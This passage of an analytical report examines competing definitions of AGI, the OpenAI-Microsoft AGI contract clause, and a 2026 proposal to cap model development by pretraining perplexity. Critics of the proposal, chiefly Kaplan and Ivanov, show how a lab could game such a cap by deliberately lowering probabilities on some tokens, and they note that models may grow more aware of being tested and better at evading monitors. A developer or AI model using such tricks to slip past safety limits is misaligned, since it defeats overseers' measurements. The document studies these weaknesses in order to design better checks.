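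His positive arguments are weaker. Chemists who try to create life begin with inert molecules, whereas AI developers begin with systems that already write software and run experiments. Life also arose once without a designer, so the difficulty of creating it in a laboratory does not show that a self-sustaining process is impossible or even unlikely. Evolution helps answer the question about gradients too. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, but it produced brains that discovered general relativity. A simple measure of success can therefore produce abilities that it does not directly reward, though this does not show that present training methods will.

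The larger problem is that Klainerman's argument only partly addresses the numbers he disputes. An AI could cause a catastrophe without inventing a new branch of science if it used existing knowledge of computer security or biology well enough. It also would not need to improve itself unaided, since thousands of engineers are improving it. Klainerman himself writes that failures of control matter even without malicious intent. He gives a good reason to distrust a forecast of 70 per cent within three years that depends on runaway self-improvement, but he does not estimate the risk without it. He also gives no date for his expectation that major advances will remain human work "for the foreseeable future", so nobody will be able to score it.

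## Who defines intelligence in research, contracts and law

Nobody can score a forecast about AGI until somebody defines AGI. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have offered many definitions, and the choice of definition affects who is competent to judge whether a system meets it. For example, an ordinary listener can judge a conversation, but a test based on profits needs an accountant. People who persuade others to adopt their definition therefore often gain authority for their own kind of expertise, which is why defining intelligence is an example of what Gieryn calls boundary work.

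### Conversation, reward and learning

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. The judge needs no qualifications. But the game measures resemblance to a person, and Turing noted that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. It also doesn't test sight, hearing or the ability to learn a job.

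Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not refer to people at all. In 2007 they defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it would earn across a vast range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, the rule by which a system chooses its next action. An environment μ is a task or miniature world that supplies observations and rewards, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weighted total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

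Suppose only two environments exist, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, for a weighted total of 0.116. Agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0, for a total of 0.094, which makes A more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that swapped the two lengths, B would rank higher, with 0.141 to A's 0.041.

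Mathematicians can prove theorems about this measure, but nobody can apply it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. An evaluator would have to pick a language and a sample of environments, and in close cases those choices would determine the ranking. The formula also leaves out computing resources, so an agent that needed a warehouse full of computers would tie with an equally successful one that ran on a phone. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites Legg and Hutter's proposal as an example of presenting a question about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's decision to count every kind of reward is itself a judgement about values, even if they could defend it as favouring no particular goal, because it gives an agent as much credit for achieving something pointless or harmful as for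 achieving something useful.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. If one program reaches a certain standard at chess after a thousand games and another needs a hundred million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. In his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that connects them.

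Anyone can mark an ARC puzzle, but applying Chollet's full definition requires knowing what a model saw in training, which outsiders usually don't know and the developer does. Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI, which would leave test designers to decide. Under his definition, knowledge alone does not count as intelligence, although patients and clients mostly pay experts for what they already know. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC does more good than harm, because media attention encourages developers to chase the top score.

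### Work, rank and psychological tests

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers and labour economists are best placed to apply this definition. They would first have to agree on what "most" means, because a system might outperform people in jobs that account for 60 per cent of wages but only 30 per cent of working hours. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and any ability nobody pays for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that it reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

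In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes its two dimensions as depth (performance on specific tasks) and breadth (generality across tasks). The lowest level, "emerging", covers systems that match or slightly exceed an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the median of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one.

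Applying the scale properly requires recruiting and testing skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, which favours large laboratories and well-funded evaluators. The percentiles also depend on who counts as a skilled adult. A model might beat the median of everyone who writes software but not the median of professional programmers. The scale covers only what a system can do on non-physical tasks, so it leaves out how the system does them and whether anyone uses it.

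Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned to psychologists who test human intelligence. By their definition, an AI system is an AGI if the breadth and depth of its mental skills at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They divide these skills into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score":

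| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is one of the 33 authors, but the paper does not restrict grading to psychologists. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, which they hope are clear enough for people to test a system themselves. Graders may then reach different totals, and readers can decide whose judgement seems reasonable. This arrangement is unusually open, though a reader who cannot check a grader's work still has to choose which expert to trust. Hendrycks and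 colleagues also warn that companies sometimes train models on material close to the tests, and advise graders to rephrase the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable, and the choice matters because GPT-5's scores are uneven. It scored 36 of the 40 points (90 per cent) for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of 60 (35 per cent) for the other six abilities. The researchers also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up the scores does not reflect this. If the weakest ability set the total, GPT-5 would score zero. For this reason, the researchers recommend publishing all ten scores.

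A more basic problem is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardised instructions let different testers repeat a procedure, but do not show that the result means the same for a language model as for a person. Psychologists trust a short memory test partly because people who do well on it tend to do well on related tasks. A model may do well for other reasons, such as having seen similar questions. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also does not settle whether good performance counts if it depends on carefully written instructions. It leaves out movement and touch, and their example questions are in English and assume a particular culture.

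### One system, different verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was not AGI because it reached only 57 per cent on their measure. Google DeepMind's researchers had classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" on their own scale, and GPT-5 was more capable, so it must have been at least that. An official who asked both groups whether GPT-5 was AGI could have heard "no" from one and "yes, at the lowest level" from the other, even if they agreed about everything GPT-5 can do.

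OpenAI has since released stronger models, but better performance does not settle the disagreement. A present-day AI agent that learns nothing permanently from its work can write notes and look them up the next day. If such agents outperformed people at most paid work, they would meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, even though they relied on notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they mask a missing ability. By their measure, an agent with no long-term storage of its own could score at most 90 per cent. An employer who cares whether the work gets done would probably find the Charter's definition more useful, while a psychologist would want to know about the missing memory.

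### The expert panel in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed if OpenAI achieved AGI, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that it had achieved AGI, and its own board had the exclusive right to make one, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

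The Charter's definition was also too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a more concrete test. OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. An accountant can verify past profits, but judging whether systems could generate that much requires a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such tests because a narrow technology can also make billions, as the iPhone has.

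In October 2025 the companies signed new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the claim, according to Microsoft (2025). Six months later they changed the terms again:

| What was at stake | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
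| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Absent from the announcement |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

After the October deal, Microsoft described the revenue share and its exclusive rights to investors as lasting "until AGI or through 2030", which suggests that they could have ended on a set date even without a verdict that AGI had been reached. An early verdict could still have saved OpenAI a large sum at Microsoft's expense.

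The companies did not explain how they would choose the panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reported a week after the deal that they had not disclosed any members, criteria or clear definition of AGI. Giving the verdict to outsiders was better than leaving it to OpenAI's board, because the companies had opposite interests in the answer. A panel acceptable to both might have been fairly neutral between them, much as commercial arbitrators are. But without published criteria, the public would have learned little from its verdict. The panel also could not raise the question itself, because it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made.

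Both chief executives had played down the term AGI, which their companies' contract depended on. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In February 2026 the companies announced that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

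The clause ended two months later. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 27 April does not mention AGI, but it makes the revenue share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported its removal. The immediate reason seems to have been commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned this might breach their contract. Under the published terms, neither company's rights or payments now depend on an expert verdict about AGI.

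### The official definition of an AI system

Lawmakers have an easier task than the two companies had, because they need to know only whether a rule covers a system, not whether the system is as intelligent as a person. Companies and their lawyers apply the rule's definition first, and regulators and courts can overrule them.

Most of the recent official definitions of AI draw on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four versions and argues that they have gradually obscured the role of human designers.

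| Document | Where the objectives come from | Is the system "designed"? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | No objectives mentioned | No | "perceive, learn and act" |

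The column on objectives supports Salvaggio. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, the EU did not bring it back, and the UN panel omitted objectives altogether. The column on design shows no steady trend. The OECD removed the word "designed", the EU restored it, as Salvaggio points out, and the last version dropped it again. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss this and suggest that both references to people gradually disappeared.

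The documents also have different authors and purposes. Only the 2023 text revises an earlier text by the same body. The EU wrote a law, while the UN panel described a technology in a scientific report, which a regulator cannot use to fine anyone. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped write *A Definition of AGI*.

Removing people from a definition can make it easier to hold them responsible. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that its system was not AI because the system had learned its objectives from data and nobody had defined them. The phrase "explicit or implicit" closes that loophole. The EU AI Act assigns human responsibility separately, by defining the "provider" who develops a system and places it on the market, and giving that provider duties. A critic would have to examine those duties as well as the definition to show that designers had escaped responsibility.

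Salvaggio is more persuasive about the language of the UN report. "Perceive" and "learn" are ordinary words for what people and animals do, and the panel adds that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". The definition obscures human responsibility, because a reader could easily forget that a company chose the data and decided what the system should learn from them. The panel could have mentioned those choices without making its definition less accurate. The report does mention them elsewhere, in a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval, where it names "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm.

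Salvaggio suspects that warnings about existential risk, including Bengio's, encourage such language and give AI companies free advertising. Even if companies do benefit, that does not show why the 40-member panel chose its words.

### Whether AGI should be the goal

Salvaggio also co-wrote, with 15 others, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which argues that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim. Its first objection is that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement. Two laboratories can both announce that they are building AGI while one pursues profitable automation and the other a theory of learning. Policymakers may then assume that the field has a common goal when it has never agreed on one.

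Vague goals also lead to bad science, because a researcher can interpret almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". They also list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including success on many tasks, success on unfamiliar data and performance that surprises people, so "general" is no clearer than "intelligence". Researchers who leave the meaning open postpone deciding what a system is for, which becomes harder later.

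The remaining objections from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concern who sets the goal. Calling the goal purely technical hides the political and ethical choices it involves. Luck and money can also promote a goal with little merit or suppress one with a great deal, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Today only a few companies can afford the largest models, which gives them unusual influence over what everyone else studies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that when journalists repeat claims that AI will replace the experts in a profession, they often don't ask those experts. The paper's recommendation is that researchers set many specific goals and involve other disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

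Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would make it a good goal for the field. They think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. They credit Google DeepMind's levels of AGI with separating disagreements that earlier definitions had confused, and concede that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids their objections. If the field must have a single aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

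That alternative is even vaguer than AGI and fails their own demand for specific goals. Almost every AI company already claims to pursue it. If universities gave up the term, that would not stop companies from trying to build what they call AGI, and outsiders would still need some agreed standard for judging whether the companies have succeeded. A profile of ten abilities is specific enough for critics to dispute each one.

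The case for specific goals is stronger when the purpose is to prevent harm, and some of the best support for it comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI and expect that some could arrive before it. These include "pandemic AI", which could design and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and "recursive AI", which could carry out AI research without people. A health ministry worried about engineered viruses should therefore ask virologists to test now whether models can design and produce them, whatever the models' AGI scores.

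## Perplexity as a measure of intelligence proposed by the labs

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of a model's general abilities that needs no human judge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and should use the score in shared safety standards. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive and president had built a wider proposal around the idea, the evaluator METR had analysed OpenAI's figures, and Anthropic's chief science officer had published a critical reply. The exchange is an unusually well-documented case of AI companies proposing the measure by which others would judge their products.

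### How loss and perplexity work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error before this second stage.

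To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a researcher looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, the negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609. Their average, the loss, is about 0.80, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 2.23. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.23 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.904, roughly that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a perplexity of about 2.47. Lower values are better on both scales. OpenAI's chart labels the loss "log-perplexity", which news reports often shorten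 to "perplexity".

Pachocki's argument that perplexity tracks intelligence starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program can store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and in three bits if the probability was one eighth. He thinks that a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress an enormous amount of data, and that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" that intelligence.

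### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of being tested.

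He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be.

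In their essay of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles from the essay. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They do not say who would check compliance or what penalty a lab would face for breaking the rules.

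The comparison with IQ is misleading. An IQ score places a person within a population, but nobody has placed people on OpenAI's scale, so a loss of 0.76 doesn't show how far a model is above or below them, which is the distance Altman and Brockman want to limit. A post on the EA Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a chart), compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 could therefore bring a much larger or smaller gain in intelligence than a fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

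*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the disclosure and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models existed, so his curve describes the past and has no forecasting record yet. Pachocki's uncertainty about which abilities will appear near a loss of 0.70 can still justify caution there, but it makes any specific limit hard to defend.

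### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) thanked Pachocki for the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

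The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
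| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | about 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | about 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | about 2.47 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | about 2.40 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most. This is a serious defect in a safety limit, which is meant to guarantee that a model is not more capable than people can handle. The index's units are also debatable, but the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

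Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open-weight models to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He fitted a line predicting a model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held at the leading labs, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap forced labs to improve their models without lowering loss. He adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount.

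Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the measure. A developer could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be brilliant at everything else. A subtler trick would be enough. If a model gave one token in every hundred, perhaps a certain punctuation mark, a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would, its loss would rise by

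0.01 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.07.

A model whose loss was 0.69 without the trick would then score 0.76, and later training could probably repair its punctuation. An inspector could catch a trick this crude by checking the losses on individual tokens, but only with access to them.

The third objection is that a lab unable to improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. In support of this, he said that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a related worry of Anthropic's, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train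 and then jump ahead as soon as the limit rose.

These objections are decisive against a cap on loss alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's counter-proposal mostly names some. Alongside loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs and verify these measures on models that nobody else can see. The measures could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab should wait a set number of days after training a new model before using it for AI research if it would advance the frontier.

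Kaplan's alternatives are no easier for an outsider to apply. The capability scores in his table come from a version of the index that Anthropic runs itself. Measuring how much AI speeds up research is harder still. METR spent time inside Anthropic on that question, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Loss, at least, is the same each time somebody runs the same test on the same model.

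### Comparing models that divide text differently

The same test can still favour one company over another. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the text no better.

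Suppose two invented models read the same 1,000 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Total loss | 200 | 220 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.220 |

Model B has the better score per token, but Model A predicted the text better because its total loss over the same characters was lower. Under a common limit of 0.60 per token, Model B would have to stop even though it is weaker, while Model A could continue. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves the problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind for his 19 models. Manheim answered that people trying in good faith to agree on a common rule should not leave others to explain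 why it needs adjusting to be fair.

The uncorrected measure would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, so Kaplan had a commercial reason to oppose it. But that matters little here, because his best examples compare OpenAI's models with one another and use OpenAI's own loss figures.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have distorted OpenAI's curve. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company did not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser used fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would have risen without any decline in the model, and part of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could be an artefact. Kaplan compared only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each lab had measured loss on its own data in its own units.

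### METR's reading of the curve

The shape of OpenAI's curve drew the most attention. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the published points, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

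A lab that started at 0.76 would take about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The slower pace would give governments time to negotiate a limit and train people to enforce it. At the faster pace, models could enter the range that worries Pachocki before anyone had agreed on a test.

A straight line through a few recent points cannot show what caused the change or whether it will last. Pachocki thinks 2027 could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, and Lorica adds that he expects AI itself to contribute to them. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the jump so far. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before it solved the problem. Brockman described the resulting model, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research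 coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply computing power it had previously been unable to use well. On this account, the steep section reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. The losses of OpenAI's next few models should help decide between the explanations.

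Cotra and colleagues also discuss what further data would help to interpret the acceleration. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) in place of dates. If compute had also jumped in 2026, the acceleration might have come mainly from OpenAI spending more on training. If not, better methods or data would be more likely causes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more of it, so their scores on code would improve faster than their general ability. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested models' abilities directly instead of comparing their loss on one fixed dataset. Ivanov's results are reassuring. He measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other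 material, all of it newer than the models' training data, and the three sets of scores correlated strongly. But he could not run the test on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

### Who could verify the number

Nobody outside OpenAI can currently repeat its measurements, because the test text is the company's private code and customers can use only the finished models, not the versions from before reinforcement learning. METR worked out what follows if the published figures are accurate, but did not confirm them. Publishing the test text would not solve the problem, since labs could then train on it, and outsiders would still need the models.

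An outside evaluator could do better by keeping its own secret collection of recent text, running it through each lab's pretrained model and reporting the loss per character. The work is technically simple. Ivanov did something similar for open models and published his code, though he had to exclude one model that would not fit on his machine. At the leading labs, an evaluator would need permission. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check a loss figure and look for signs of gaming. It is less certain that they could publish their findings, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its October assessment.

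OpenAI still deserves considerable credit for publishing the figures. It accepted that competitors would learn where it stood, and critics immediately used the data against its proposal. Without those 13 losses, METR could not have found the acceleration, gw could not have disputed its cause, and Kaplan would have lacked his most effective example. The disclosure also put pressure on Anthropic. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on the company to publish its scores and complained that it had not named a concrete alternative measure. Four days later Kaplan published the scores and named an alternative.

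Some of the approval initially appeared more authoritative than it was. Mowshowitz first wrote that METR had confirmed what OpenAI gave up by making the disclosure. The corrected post, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), attributes the confirmation to Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally. Readers of the first version would have taken one person's remark for the judgement of an outside evaluator. Tenobrus had also doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

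Anthropic's disclosures on 4 December support that last point. The company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far below outside estimates. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, would rather cap compute than loss, partly because a cap on what models can do lets labs keep accumulating better methods. Compute is also harder than loss to disguise with a punctuation trick. But outsiders learned that their compute estimates were too high only when Anthropic chose to tell them.

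## What AI labs know that outsiders do not, and who can check them

Outsiders depend on the labs for most facts about frontier models, including how much computing power went into them. A lab's staff can work with a model for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. They also have versions without the usual safeguards, records of what customers do with the product, and enough computers to repeat a test at full scale. They therefore see most of the evidence of a new danger first, and their employer, which sells the product, decides how much of that evidence to publish and when.

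### How much of the field is in industry

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 per cent), universities produced one, and most of the rest were joint projects. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. Other criteria would change the shares somewhat, but the gap between companies and universities is too wide for that to matter much.

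Companies produced 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1 per cent for universities. Their share is higher, at 22 per cent, for papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 of these papers to universities, 1,425 to companies and 239 to others.

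There are signs that AI companies are publishing less of what they know. According to Stanford HAI, industry wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even as its share of notable models grew. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because citations to the newest papers are still accumulating and papers that companies write with universities are counted separately. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and then fell to 40, according to Fudan University.

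Many researchers have moved to industry too. An earlier edition of Stanford's index reported that 71 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in North America in 2022 took jobs in industry and 20 per cent in universities. In 2011 the two shares were about equal. Those who stay in universities have far less computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train models, at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a public programme, supported about 900 American research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. It helps with many projects but not with training a frontier model.

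Academics could learn more by working with company researchers, but *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the two groups collaborated less than would be expected on AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025. Most people who publish about AI methods therefore still work at universities, while companies have most of the evidence about the most capable systems. A professor may be a better authority than a lab on whether a test is well designed, but a much worse one on how an unreleased model performed.

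### One claim, from the lab to the law

Labs share much of what they know in system cards, which are published with a model and describe its abilities, the tests it went through and the risks its developer found. A system card is testimony, because readers have only the company's word for most of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare it to a company's financial statements, which investors would not normally accept without an independent audit. A safety case goes further and sets out a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can look for gaps in that argument even without seeing the evidence behind each step.

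A claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows where checking is possible. The company argued that there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Anthropic tests its models on AI research tasks and monitors its own work for signs of acceleration | Nothing, without access |
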